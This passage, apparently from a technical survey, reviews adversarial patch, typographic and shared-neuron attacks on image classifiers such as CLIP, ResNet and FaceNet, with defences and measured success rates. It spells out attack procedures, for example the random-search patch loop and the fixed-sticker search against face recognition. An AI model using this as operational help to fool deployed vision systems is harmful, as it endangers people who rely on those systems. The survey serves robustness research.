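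The team also tested two settings of the search on 100 random pairs of classes. Screening more library pictures improved the final ten, as one would expect. Training more synthetic patches made little difference, and any number from 4 to 64 gave similar results. Casper and colleagues suggest that the synthetic patches are redundant, because separate searches for the same pair tend to find the same features. (Most random pairs are unrelated, however, and natural patches rarely work on unrelated classes, so there may have been little room for improvement.)

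This redundancy means that an attack can use 4 synthetic patches instead of 30, which reduces the number of runs from about 76,000 to about 23,000. But it also means that the search may overlook other weaknesses of the same pair, and the team recommends developing more diverse patches. The unit weights would make this difficult, because if half of the synthetic patches used stripes and the other half used fur, the formula could set the weights for both features to zero. A diverse set of patches would need a different formula, or a separate search for each kind of patch.

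### Describing the patches automatically

SNAFUE still needs a person to describe the ten pictures. Casper and colleagues tried to automate this with BLIP, an image-captioning model, and a 2022 version of ChatGPT. BLIP captioned each picture, and ChatGPT then summarised what the ten captions had in common.

Casper and colleagues tried this on five sets of patches. It worked for the cats and the children. The summary for the black and white birds included birds but not their colours, and the one for the red and orange cars included vehicles, mainly cars, but again no colour. ChatGPT found no common theme in the parallel lines. The team concluded that a person was clearly better at the task.

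The failures occurred because ChatGPT received only the captions, and a caption usually just names the objects in a picture. If BLIP's captions omitted the color of the cars, ChatGPT could not detect that all the cars were red.

Newer captioning methods address parts of this problem. *ImageSet2Text* (Riccio, Galati et al., 2025) uses a language model to generate specific questions about a random sample of the images, starting with their content, background and style. It then checks each proposed answer against the whole set and keeps it only if it fits at least 80% of the images. Questions about colour could have identified the red cars. The method is meant for hundreds or thousands of images, but a user could run it on a longer list of successful patches.

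Knowing how the successful patches differ from the unsuccessful ones would be even more useful. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) defines this task as finding a description that is more true of one set than of another. SNAFUE already produces suitable sets, since it screens 300 pictures and rejects 290. If all the pictures show cars but only the successful ones show red cars, the comparison suggests that the colour matters.

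### Later work

No known study from 2024 to 2026 has repeated the 5,000-pair experiment on another network or developed SNAFUE into a better search for natural patches. The only known reuse by someone else was in a competition to find planted triggers, where Hieu Minh Nguyen used SNAFUE and identified one of four secret triggers (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*).

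Other researchers have automated related tasks. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024) uses descriptions of neurons to generate adversarial images for CLIP, without searching a library. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues built an agent that looks for features a vision model relies on, described in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025). The agent, which runs on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, proposes an explanation, generates or edits images to test it, and revises it when the vision model's scores don't fit.

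After the agent settles on an explanation, a separate evaluation tests it on new images, half showing the object with the supposed feature and half without it. If the scores for the two halves are too similar, the agent starts another round. It usually stops after two to four rounds. For example, it found that the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

SNAFUE's descriptions lack a test like the one Li and colleagues used. For the envelopes, that test would compare the network's confidence in "carton" on newly generated pictures of envelopes with and without cats. However, Li and colleagues did not search for copy/paste attacks, and their agent looks at one class at a time instead of a source and a target.

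## Written labels and shared neurons in image-text models

The ImageNet networks that SNAFUE attacks can only output one of 1,000 fixed classes. CLIP, which OpenAI announced in 2021, learned from captioned pictures instead, and its users can type in any class names for it to choose from. This gives an attacker two new ways to get a chosen wrong label. They can write a word in the scene, such as the name of the target class, or add objects that happen to share neurons with that class.

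### How CLIP chooses a label

CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into a vector and a text encoder that turns a phrase into a vector of the same length. Training adjusts both so that a picture's vector points in nearly the same direction as its caption's vector.

To classify a picture I, a user puts each class name c into a template such as "A photo of a dog", encodes the phrases, and takes the class with the highest cosine similarity:

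label = arg max_c cos(M_image(I), M_text(c))

Let x be the picture's vector, and let t and s be the vectors for the target and source phrases, all scaled to length 1. The target beats the source when

x·(t − s) > 0

This has the same form as the margin in the cell formula, but the vectors of the two phrases replace the learned class weights. If x·s is 0.26 and x·t is 0.21, the attacker must add something that raises x·(t − s) by more than 0.05.

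A written word can shift an image-text model's prediction toward a target class because training captions often repeat words visible in the picture, so the image encoder learned to link a written word to the thing it names. An unrelated object can also shift the prediction if it activates neurons that also support the target class.

### A word as the trigger

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a convolutional network. They found neurons that respond to the same idea in very different forms, including one that responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a summary of this work, describes another that responds to both piggy banks and a row of three dollar signs. Writing the dollar signs over a picture of a dog made the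 model classify the picture as a piggy bank.

To measure these typographic attacks, the team wrote a text at the same eight places on each of 1,000 ImageNet validation photographs. An attack succeeded if it changed the top class from another class to the target. The classifier was a linear layer trained on CLIP's image activations, so this test did not compare images with class names.

| Written text | Target class | How the team found the text | Success rate |
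|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | looking through neurons | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | trying class names | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | looking through neurons | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | looking through neurons | 36.4% |

The best attacks reached a 97% success rate. Goh and colleagues call these results competitive with Brown and colleagues' patch, since the text changed only about 7% of the pixels. But the 7% counts only the pixels in the letters, and the eight copies of the text are spread over the picture, so the attack can affect a much larger area than a patch with the same number of pixels.

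These rates are for texts the team picked because they worked. The team found "shark", "pizza", "iPod" and several others by searching all the ImageNet class names for short ones that were effective as attacks. An average class name may do much worse.

Examining neurons suggested attack texts such as "meow", which a search through class names can't find. Trying a few thousand common English words might have found them too, but Goh and colleagues did not make that comparison. The idea for the attack came from the model's behaviour as well as its neurons. According to their paper's credits, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read, and proposed the attacks after the team discovered that CLIP was using text to classify images.

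Carrying out the attack requires no access to the model. The team stuck handwritten labels on household objects, and these often changed the classification. However, the method depends on the language, as the team found no case in which these models linked a word in a non-Latin script to its meaning.

Most typographic attacks reveal the same general fault, that the model treats the name of a thing as evidence that the thing is there. In this respect, writing "pizza" on a photograph of a chihuahua resembles the control that pastes in a crop of the target, although a label of "pizza" is still clearly wrong because the picture contains no pizza. "Meow" and the dollar signs are more informative because they show what other text the model links to a class.

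### Recent measurements

Researchers now test typographic attacks on several shared image datasets. RTA-100 (1,000 images), Disentangling (180) and PAINT (110) contain photographs of objects with a wrong label on a sticky note. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) also made a larger synthetic set, ImageNet-100-Typo, by printing the name of a wrong class at a random place on each photograph from 100 ImageNet classes.

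They tested five OpenCLIP models, which are openly available versions of CLIP that use a vision transformer to encode images. This table gives the share of images on which each model still named the object correctly. The last two columns are for defences explained below.

| Model, from smallest to largest | No text | Wrong name added | Some heads switched off | Text blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
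| ViT-B | 74.4% | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% |
| ViT-L | 79.8% | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% |
| ViT-H | 83.7% | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| ViT-G | 83.2% | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 85.1% | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% |

A single wrong name lowers the models' accuracy by 23 to 37 percentage points. Larger models are not much better protected, since the second-largest loses the most. The table doesn't show how many images the models classified as the written label. The models may assign some images to a third class, and an image they already misclassified can switch to the written label without lowering accuracy.

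In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested models of the same five sizes in November 2026. They added a more varied set of images, in which an image-editing model puts the text into the photograph. Average accuracy was 57.7% on these images and between 45.6% and 55.1% on the three sticky-note sets, compared with 81.5% on ordinary photographs from 100 ImageNet classes.

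Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) found in *From What to How* that writing class descriptions with a template such as "an image of..." made CLIP better at telling real members of a class from pictures that merely contain misleading text. An attack's success rate therefore depends partly on the user's wording, which an outside attacker may not know.

### Switching off the heads that respond to text

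These models gather information from the image in a vector called the class token, then compare its final value with the class names. Each layer has several attention heads. Each head computes its own weights over the squares, takes a weighted sum of information from them, and adds the result to the class token.

Hufe and colleagues first asked at which layer the class token contains the written word. They trained two linear classifiers on the class token at every layer, one to predict the object and one to predict the word. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. At the last layer, the word classifier was more than 99% accurate.

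To find the heads responsible, they then added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured what share of each head's attention to the squares went to the text. A few heads in the second half had unusually high shares. The team switched off heads one at a time, starting with the highest share, by setting each head's contribution to the class token to zero. They left a head on if switching it off did not improve accuracy on images with text. They stopped when accuracy on normal images had fallen by one percentage point or when ten heads in a row had brought no improvement.

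This removed between 4.5% and 10.1% of the heads, for example 8 of the 144 in the smallest model. Accuracy rose by 17 to 22 points on ImageNet-100-Typo and by 9 to 31 points on the sticky-note sets, which the team had not used to choose the heads. To check that these heads caused the errors, the team changed how much of the heads' attention went to the class token instead of the squares. Attacks became weaker when the heads attended less to the squares and stronger when they attended more.

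The method also helped WhyLesionCLIP, a version of CLIP for skin lesions. The model correctly classified 84.1% of images in one melanoma dataset. Adding misleading text reduced this to 62.1%, and switching off the heads brought it back up to 81.4%.

But a simpler defence that ignores the network's internals did better on ImageNet-100-Typo for all five models. It runs a text detector on each picture and blurs whatever text it finds. For ViT-G, accuracy was 79.6% with blurring and 68.8% with the heads switched off. Blurring also left accuracy on ordinary photographs within 0.3 points of the original. Its disadvantage is that the detector has to run on every picture, whereas switching off the heads takes one round of work per model. (Printed words in standard fonts may also be easier to detect than handwriting on a crumpled note.)

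Switching off the heads makes the model worse at recognising words. Accuracy on a word-recognition test fell by 8 to 30 points. The defence may also fail in larger systems such as LLaVA, which answers questions about images. These systems use the vectors for the individual squares as well as the class token, so they can still receive information about the text.

Hufe and colleagues did not test attacks designed to get around their defence, arguing that such a test is not feasible because nobody can compute gradients for a typographic attack. But the test seems possible without gradients, since an attacker could try many words, sizes and positions and keep whatever works.

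Liu and colleagues found the heads without using labelled images. They trained a sparse dictionary for each head, which breaks its output into a few recognisable features, and collected the pictures that activate each feature most. These pictures look alike if the feature responds to an object, but often share only similar words if it responds to text. One of their scores therefore measures how similar the pictures are. Another uses gradients to measure how much a feature depends on the squares that contain text.

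Switching off the heads chosen by the second score raised average accuracy on the sticky-note sets to between 70.8% and 75.8%, compared with 63.7% to 70.9% for Dyslexify. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by an average of 0.4 points with this score and 1.0 with the other. The largest drop was 2.9 points, on the largest model. Liu and colleagues then switched off a head only when its output for a picture was unusually large compared with its output for pictures without text. This reduced the largest drop from 2.9 points to 0.4 and kept most of the protection.

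### Finding concepts that share a neuron

The second route starts from the neurons. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt describe neurons in words and use the descriptions to produce pictures that CLIP misclassifies. They describe each neuron by what it contributes to the output, whereas earlier methods used the images that activate it.

That contribution is hard to isolate. A neuron's direct effect on the output is almost constant from one image to the next. Deleting the neuron shows little, because others carry the same information. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore follow the path from a neuron through the later attention heads to the output, which they call its second-order effect. The full attack has five steps:

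1. Compute the second-order effect of neuron n on image I:

   φ_n(I) = Σ p_i(I) · a_i(I) · (P W w_n)

The sum covers every square i and every head in the later layers. The neuron's activation at square i is p_i, and a_i is the weight that the head gives to this square when it updates the class token. The vector w_n is what the active neuron adds to a square's vector, W is the head's fixed matrix, and P converts the result into the space that pictures and phrases share. Only p_i and a_i depend on the image.

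2. Replace the effect with a single direction, so that φ_n(I) ≈ x_n(I)·r_n + b_n. The direction r_n is the one along which the neuron's largest effects vary most, x_n(I) is a number that depends on the image, and b_n is the average effect.

3. Write r_n as a weighted sum of the vectors of a few words:

   r_n ≈ Σ_j γ_jn · M_text(word j)

   The words come from a list of the 30,000 most common in English, and at most 128 of the weights γ_jn differ from zero.

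4. Choose a source and a target, compute v = M_text(target) − M_text(source), and select the 100 neurons whose directions align most strongly with v, either positively or negatively. Then give each word a contribution score:

   score_j = Σ_n γ_jn · (v·r_n)

5. Give the 25 highest-scoring words to a language model, which writes short scene descriptions that contain the source and many of these words but not the target. A text-to-image model then draws the scenes.

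As an example of step 4, suppose the source is "cat", the target is "dog", and only two neurons have "elephant" in their decomposition. The first has v·r = 0.4 and a weight of 0.5 for "elephant", and the second has v·r = −0.2 and a weight of −0.3. The score is 0.4 × 0.5 + (−0.2) × (−0.3) = 0.26. The second neuron supports "cat" and elephants counteract it, so its two negative numbers multiply to raise the score.

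Gandelsman and colleagues checked the approximations on ViT-B/32, a 12-layer CLIP model. Replacing each neuron's effect with a single direction barely changed accuracy on ImageNet. Using 128 words per neuron brought accuracy close to the original level. Each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images. The words also show that one neuron can respond to unrelated concepts. One neuron's four strongest words are "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", so it responds to both boats and cars. The attack exploits this kind of overlap when it tries to make CLIP classify a ship as an automobile.

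### Results of the shared-neuron attack

The team tested five pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. For each pair, they generated ten images from each of ten descriptions and repeated the experiment three times. They compared the attack with three alternatives. The first used 100 random neurons. The second used the indirect effect, which is the change in output from replacing a neuron's activation with its average. The third chose the words whose text vectors were most similar to v, without using the neurons.

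The table gives the average number of images out of 100 that fooled the classifier:

| Source and target | Random neurons | Indirect effect | Similar words | Second-order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse to automobile | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| Dog to deer | 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| Bird to frog | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Ship to truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Ship to automobile | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

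The attack fooled the classifier on about 10 images in 100, averaged over the five pairs, compared with about 2 in 100 for the similar-words method. This is some of the better evidence that looking inside a network helps to find triggers, because all the methods used the same language model, image generator and number of images. The similar-words method is also a sensible alternative that an attacker could use.

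The advantage is clearer for some pairs than for others. For bird to frog, the standard deviation over the three runs was 4.5 for the attack and 2.9 for similar words, so the difference of 3 could be due to chance. Ten images from one description also show much the same scene, so a single lucky description can add several successes.

The team removed images by hand if they contained the target or did not contain the source. They had to, because the image generator sometimes leaves out an object or draws the wrong one. But they don't report how many images they removed or whether the person judging them knew which method had produced each one. A strange-looking dog in a forest could count as a dog or a deer, and decisions like this matter when most of the counts are below 10.

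The classifier also had only two classes to choose from. If a crowded scene hardly looks like a dog, CLIP still has to label it "dog" or "deer", so every mistake counts as a success for the targeted attack. With all ten CIFAR-10 classes, some of these images would probably be assigned to other classes instead.

An attacker who can test images on the classifier could also generate scenes with random words and keep the ones that work. At the rates in the table, a successful dog-to-deer image would take about 300 tries with random neurons and four or five with the attack. For ship to truck, none of the 300 images from the random version worked. Knowing the neurons therefore saves many tries, but the attacker still has to generate and check images.

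### Whole scenes instead of pasted objects

Each attack image is a new picture of a whole scene, so it has no original photograph to be compared with and no clean rate to subtract. The random-neuron version has to serve as the comparison, and it measures only how often such crowded scenes fool CLIP in general.

The cause of an error is also harder to identify. The language model had instructions to mention as many objects and animals from the word list as possible and to use almost no other words, so the source may be small or partly hidden behind several other things. The image generator can also cause problems, for example by drawing the dog with longer legs because the description mentions a forest. The team's heatmaps suggest that the added objects contribute most to the wrong label. Pasting one of these objects into ordinary photographs of dogs, or regenerating the same scene without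 it, would test this more directly.

Generated scenes have an advantage over pasted patches because nothing in them has to look cut out. Someone could also arrange the same objects in front of a real camera, but the team did not try this.

The two routes may overlap, because the instructions suggested showing a place name such as Paris through a landmark or "next to a sign saying 'Paris'". If the generator drew readable signs, some successes could be partly typographic. Rerunning the attack on a model with its text heads switched off would show how much the written words contribute.

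### Sparse autoencoders as a guide

The shared-neuron attack depends on neurons that mix several concepts. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

x ≈ b + Σ_j a_j v_j

Training minimises the squared error of this sum plus a penalty on the sizes of the a_j, so that most of them are zero for any one image. Some versions instead keep only the largest few. Each direction v_j is called a feature and ideally represents one concept.

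Researchers have mainly used sparse autoencoder features to understand and steer vision models. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) tested whether the features help classifiers handle unfamiliar kinds of images and whether they can control an image generator. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) changed CLIP's output by setting individual features to a high value. In a sample from one layer, features could steer the output towards about 550 of 5,000 vocabulary words, compared with about 50 for neurons.

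This gives an attacker many more concepts to choose from. But Joseph and colleagues set the features inside the model, whereas an attacker who can reach the model only through a camera has to find something in the world that activates them.

Dreyer and colleagues came closer to choosing misleading inputs. They trained sparse autoencoders with 30,000 features on CLIP's class token and estimated how much each feature contributes to the similarity y between a picture and a class name:

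R_j ≈ a_j · ∂y/∂a_j

This approximates how far y would fall if the feature were zero. For each ImageNet class, they first measured each feature's contribution on photographs of that class. They then flagged features that contributed far more than usual on pictures of other things that CLIP confidently matched to the class.

After people inspected the flagged features, the team had more than 220 failure cases. The causes included written text, objects or backgrounds that often appear with a class, and ambiguous class names. "Crane", for example, can mean a bird or a machine, so a picture of the machine is a reasonable match for the word even if ImageNet's class is the bird. Most of this work finds existing pictures that mislead CLIP, rather than something to add to images of a chosen source class.

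One experiment did use a sparse autoencoder to find a simple trigger that people can describe. Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier on WhyLesionCLIP's image vectors to separate melanoma from other skin lesions. A feature for a red tint in the background was among the most influential for "non-melanoma". When the team added red colouring, the classifier's accuracy on melanoma images fell from 80.5% to 59.9%. With only two classes, every error on these images is a melanoma labelled "non-melanoma", so the tint raised the rate of that error by 20.6 percentage points. Testing other tints would show whether any unusual colour has the same effect.

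For a chosen pair of classes, an attacker could rank the features by how strongly they support t − s and then add objects that activate the highest-ranked ones. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found that the part of a picture where a feature is most active may not contain the objects that activate it, because attention moves information between squares. One feature, which they call "Despair", was most active on an empty patch of floor, but the cause was a combination of spilled pills and a frowning face elsewhere in the picture, so pasting the floor into another image would not activate the feature.

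Han and colleagues instead trace a feature's activation back through the network to the squares that caused it. To test this, they started with a blank image and restored squares in order of importance. The activation returned faster when they ranked squares by tracing than when they ranked them by how active the feature was there. The difference was small for the majority of features, which are active in the same place as their cause. Among the first 100 features in each layer, the team judged very few in the early layers to be active away from their cause, and the share peaked at about 14% in layer 22 of 24.

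## Searches that do not look inside the model

Most of the methods so far compute gradients or read activations in the model under attack. An attacker can also search for triggers by submitting images and observing the model's outputs, with each image counting as one query. If this finds equally good triggers for the same effort, looking inside the model gave no advantage. But effort is hard to compare because some methods mainly use queries and others mainly use a person's time.

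### Keeping the random changes that help

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, change a patch at random and keep each change that raises the target's confidence. They made universal patches of 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the image, by running this search on 30 photographs at once. They wanted patches that work on any class, but an attacker interested in one pair of classes could take all 30 photographs from the source class. The loop would then be:

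1. Pick 30 photographs of the source class and a random position on each.
2. Fill the patch with overlapping squares of random sizes and strong colours.
3. Paste the patch onto all 30 photographs, query the model on each, and add up −log P(target). Call the sum L.
4. Recolour one randomly chosen square inside the patch and compute L again.
5. If L has fallen, keep the change. Otherwise, undo it.
6. Go back to step 4, using smaller squares as the search goes on. After every 10,000 rounds, pick new photographs and positions.
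7. Stop after 100,000 rounds and test the patch on photographs the search has not used.

The search runs for 100,000 rounds of 30 queries each, or about 3 million queries per pair. (The paper's main text gives the budget as 100,000 queries, but according to its appendix, each round runs the classifier 30 times.) SNAFUE needs about 76,000 runs of the network per pair, roughly a fortieth as many, although it searches for ordinary photographs and also needs gradients.

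On new photographs and in new positions, the universal patches reached their target 70.8% of the time on VGG16 and 30.4% on ResNet-50, averaged over ten target classes. Success varied widely between classes. On ResNet-50, patches for "digital clock" succeeded 92.5% of the time, while patches for "colobus", a monkey, never did. For "Rottweiler", the average was 44%, with a standard deviation of 29 points between runs that differed only in their random seed, so one failed run is weak evidence that no good patch exists.

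An attacker can also estimate a gradient by slightly changing the pixels in random directions and comparing the model's confidences. In the same test, the best result from two such methods was 45.8% on VGG16 and 15.5% on ResNet-50. Random search did better on both networks, perhaps because it doesn't need several queries to make a rough gradient estimate before each step.

For a patch that only has to work on one photograph, the search can also choose the position. Every tenth step moves the patch instead of recolouring it. The maximum move starts at three quarters of the image's width and shrinks as the search goes on. With a patch of 40 by 40 pixels, a random target for each photograph and a limit of 50,000 queries, Croce and colleagues succeeded on 72.7% of images against VGG16 and 55.6% against ResNet-50.

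### Textures from the target class

Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020), in *PatchAttack*, narrowed the set of candidate patches before searching. They had found that plain coloured rectangles rarely produce a chosen label, since a rectangle can hide the original object but adds little evidence for the target class. They therefore prepared 30 textures for each ImageNet class, such as patterns of leopard fur.

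To make the textures, they ran training photographs through VGG19 and recorded which of its features tend to occur together, regardless of position. They sorted these records into 30 groups per class and optimised a noise image to match each group. The attack uses reinforcement learning to train a small network that chooses where to put a patch, which texture to use and which part of that texture to cut out. The reward is the logarithm of the target's confidence. If the first patch isn't enough, the attack adds another, up to a total of ten.

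The table compares targeted attacks on ResNet-50, each limited to 50,000 queries per image. For the single-texture row, Croce and colleagues ran the method of Yang and colleagues with one patch.

| Search | Patches | Area covered | Target reached | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 1 | 3.2% | 55.6% | 30,290 |
| Texture, single patch | 1 | 3.2% | 6.0% | 31,690 |
| Textures, 2% of the image each | up to 10 | 7.8% | 97.6% | 15,728 |
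| Textures, 4% each | up to 10 | 10.0% | 99.7% | 8,643 |
| Textures, 10% each | up to 10 | 15.4% | 100% | 3,747 |
| Coloured rectangles | 3 | 18.5% | 25.9% | 28,361 |

The textures are clearly better than plain colours, but they need to cover a large area. With a single small patch, random search succeeds about nine times as often as the textures do, because it can use any pixel pattern, not just natural-looking fur or scales.

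The query counts also exclude the preparation. Each texture took 10,000 gradient steps on VGG19, so the 30 textures for one target class took 300,000. These steps don't use the model under attack, which helps an attacker who pays per query or fears detection, but they do require access to the internals of VGG19.

The attack can be used on any pair of source and target classes, but its triggers reveal little about the specific pair. A patch of leopard fur is a piece of the target class, much like the crops used as a control for SNAFUE. It shows that the network uses texture as evidence of a leopard, whatever the source class.

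*Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2022) also uses reinforcement learning, but uses it to search over the patch's pixels and position together. Its tests include a commercial face-recognition service.

### Moving an ordinary sticker

*Adversarial Sticker* (Wei, Guo and Yu, 2021) has the smallest set of candidates. The attack uses a cartoon-like sticker that anyone could buy, keeps its design fixed, and searches only over its position on the face and its angle. The sticker must not cover features such as the eyes or mouth.

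There were few enough candidates to compare the proposed search with an exhaustive one, which tried 30 angles at every permitted position until one worked. On the face-recognition model FaceNet, the exhaustive search changed the predicted identity for 79.5% of faces and took 11,640 queries on average. The proposed search succeeded on 76.3% with only 478 queries.

The search uses an evolutionary algorithm that starts with 120 random placements, combines the better ones and keeps the results that score best. A standard version succeeded on only 29.0% of faces. Wei and colleagues had noticed that successful positions usually lie next to each other, so their version also tries the neighbours of good positions. Once a rival identity comes close to the true one, their version switches to promoting that rival. Both changes come from observing the model's outputs, and together they more than doubled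 the success rate.

Those figures count any wrong identity as a success. When the attack had to produce a chosen identity, it succeeded on 50.0% of faces with the same sticker and took 715 queries. However, the chosen identity was always the one the model already ranked second out of 5,749. An arbitrary target would probably be much harder, since a fixed sticker contains nothing specific to that person.

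### Pasting in pieces of the target

Diehl, Brunner and Knoll (2019), in *Copy and Paste*, attack a model that returns only a label. They ultimately want a faint change to the whole image, but they begin with a copy/paste attack. They take photographs of the target class, use a second network to find the most important region of each, and paste these regions into the source photograph at random sizes and positions. They make 50 of these images and try them in order, starting with the one closest to the original, until the model returns the target label.

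The attack typically took no more than about ten queries, and it eventually worked for all 1,000 photographs, each with a random target class. Hardly any targeted attack needs fewer queries. But one of the pictures is a water bottle with a lion's face pasted onto it, and "lion" is a reasonable label for it. Diehl and colleagues themselves say that a picture visibly containing both objects should not count as adversarial.

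The second stage then fades the pasted piece by repeatedly taking a small random step, moving the picture closer to the original, and keeping the result only if the label is still the target. Attacks of this kind usually start from a complete photograph of the target class. Starting from a pasted piece instead reduced the median number of queries from 5,485 to 1,541, or 72%. Retuning the second stage lowered it to 1,028, which is the 81% reduction the team reports.

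Bi and Qu, in *Copy-paste attacks*, copied elements such as an arrow or the letters "ST" from one traffic sign onto another and showed the result to the camera of a model car. They designed ten patterns by hand, without using a score or a search. The patterns lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on four kinds of sign from 91% to 43%. In one example, the network labelled a right-turn sign with "ST" added as a stop sign, with 67% confidence.

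Bi and Qu give examples of errors the attacker chose but do not report a targeted success rate. They also count an attack as successful when the car only hesitates because no class exceeds 50%. With only four classes, a random error would match the attacker's target one time in three.

### Changing one thing in a rendered scene

The searches above can find a patch without explaining it. Other methods search over scenes that a person can describe from the start. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) places three-dimensional models of objects in computer-generated scenes. The user lists what may vary, such as the background, viewpoint or lighting, and the software renders combinations of these and records the classifier's predictions. Each combination requires one rendering and one query.

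In one of their case studies, a ResNet-18 recognised a coffee mug less often when its inside was visible. Most mugs in ImageNet contain coffee, so the team guessed that the network was relying on the coffee, and rendered the mug with different mixtures of coffee, milk and water. With the viewpoint fixed, the predicted label stayed the same across all mixtures in only 20.7% of cases. Adding water shifted the predictions towards "bucket", and adding milk shifted them towards "cup" or "pill bottle". One person got from the guess to these results in less than a day.

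"A mug of milk looks like a pill bottle" is the same kind of claim as "whale plus baseball gives shark", and finding it didn't require looking at activations. The mug was easy to attack, though, because its label was already unstable. The network recognised the rendered mug only 13.4% of the time, even in simple poses on a white background.

Leclerc and colleagues also rebuilt some scenes with real objects in a real room. For each object, they chose five renderings the network had classified correctly and five it had misclassified. In 85% of cases, the network was either right on both the photograph and the rendering or wrong on both, compared with 50% expected by chance.

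The case studies search for errors in general. A user could sort the recorded answers by a chosen target class, but would still have to decide what to vary, and most of the insight comes from that decision. For example, the software tested milk only because someone had thought of it.

### Generating scenes until the chosen error appears

Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, leave the idea to the software as well, and their method can start from a chosen pair. For "fly" and "bee", it works as follows:

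1. Generate realistic pictures of flies until the classifier has labelled 20 of them "bee".
2. Group similar failures and have a captioning model describe them.
3. Generate new pictures of flies from each description, and measure how often the classifier now says "bee".
4. Shorten the best description, checking that it still has the effect.

They tried three pairs on a ResNet-50. The last two columns show how many pictures they had to generate to collect 20 of the chosen errors, first without the added description and then with it.

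| Pair | Added description | Target rate without it | Target rate with it | Pictures without | Pictures with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat to snow leopard | green background | 0.00022% | 0.0032% | 9.1 million | 625,000 |
| Fly to bee | on a flower | 0.0014% | 0.72% | 1.4 million | 2,800 |
| Crayfish to chainlink fence | in a net | 0.00047% | 1.73% | 4.3 million | 1,200 |

A net makes the fence error thousands of times more likely, but the error still occurs in fewer than 2 in 100 pictures. This makes the net a much weaker targeted attack than a copy/paste patch that works on half of the source images.

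The generated pictures may understate the effect, because the generator tends to draw an object in its most typical form. The same classifier got 8% of ImageNet's fly photographs wrong, compared with 0.48% of the generated ones. Four of 30 real photographs of crayfish in nets from Google Image Search were labelled "chainlink fence", compared with none of 30 ordinary crayfish photographs. With another generator, DALL·E 2, adding the flower raised the number of flies labelled "bee" from 0 to 9 out of 30.

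A person can still write a description that causes more errors than the one found automatically. When Wiles and colleagues tested pictures of a Persian cat walking through snow, the classifier labeled 0.016% of them "snow leopard", five times the rate with the green background that the method had found. Anyone might think of snow after reading the name of the target class, so a fair test of a search should include a few minutes of guessing from the class names.

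### People and language models choosing what to test

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduces AdaVision, a tool that helps a user find a model's failures by searching LAION-5B, a collection of 5 billion captioned images. The user types a topic such as "stop sign", and CLIP finds matching images. The user then marks some of the model's answers as right or wrong, and the tool searches for images that match both the topic and the earlier failures. When a topic is exhausted, the language model GPT-3 suggests new ones based on those that produced the most errors.

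Forty people with training in machine learning tested the tool on classifiers, object detectors and captioning models. Each person spent 15 to 20 minutes with the full tool and the same amount of time with a version that searched only by topic name. They found almost twice as many failures with the full tool. Twelve people found at least two separate weaknesses with it, compared with one person using the simpler version.

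Some of the discoveries would make good triggers. The classifier ViT-H/14 tended to label scenes with a kitchen countertop "microwave" and scenes with a witch's hat "cauldron", even when those objects were absent. But the users had chosen only what to test, such as bananas or brooms, and found these target labels during testing. Nobody pasted a witch's hat into ordinary photographs of brooms, so the rest of the Halloween scene could also be the cause.

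Domino, an automatic method that Gao and colleagues used for comparison, groups the errors a model makes on an existing test set and describes each group in words. It takes little compute, because the model labels the test set only once. However, the groups that people found with AdaVision had failure rates two to three times as high. The team points out that Domino can form a group from a handful of errors with no common cause, especially when the model rarely makes mistakes. For example, a model with 90% accuracy on 50 validation photographs of bananas makes only five errors to group.

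For a chosen pair, the test set may contain no errors to group. In the three pairs that Wiles and colleagues studied, the classifier never made the chosen error on ImageNet's own test photographs. Clustering therefore finds only confusions that a test set already contains, and can't be used to search for a particular new one.

GPT-3 and the captioning models of 2022 were far weaker than today's models, which could do much of what the person did in these studies. Li and colleagues' self-reflective agent already does some of this, but only for one class at a time.

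### Comparisons at equal cost

Croce and colleagues compared random search with a white-box attack that uses gradients. For patches made for a single image, the white-box attack succeeded on 99.4% of images against VGG16 and 94.8% against ResNet-50, while random search succeeded on 72.7% and 55.6%. The white-box attack took 1,000 gradient steps and tested four small shifts of the patch at each step, or roughly 5,000 runs of the network. Random search used more than 20,000 runs on average.

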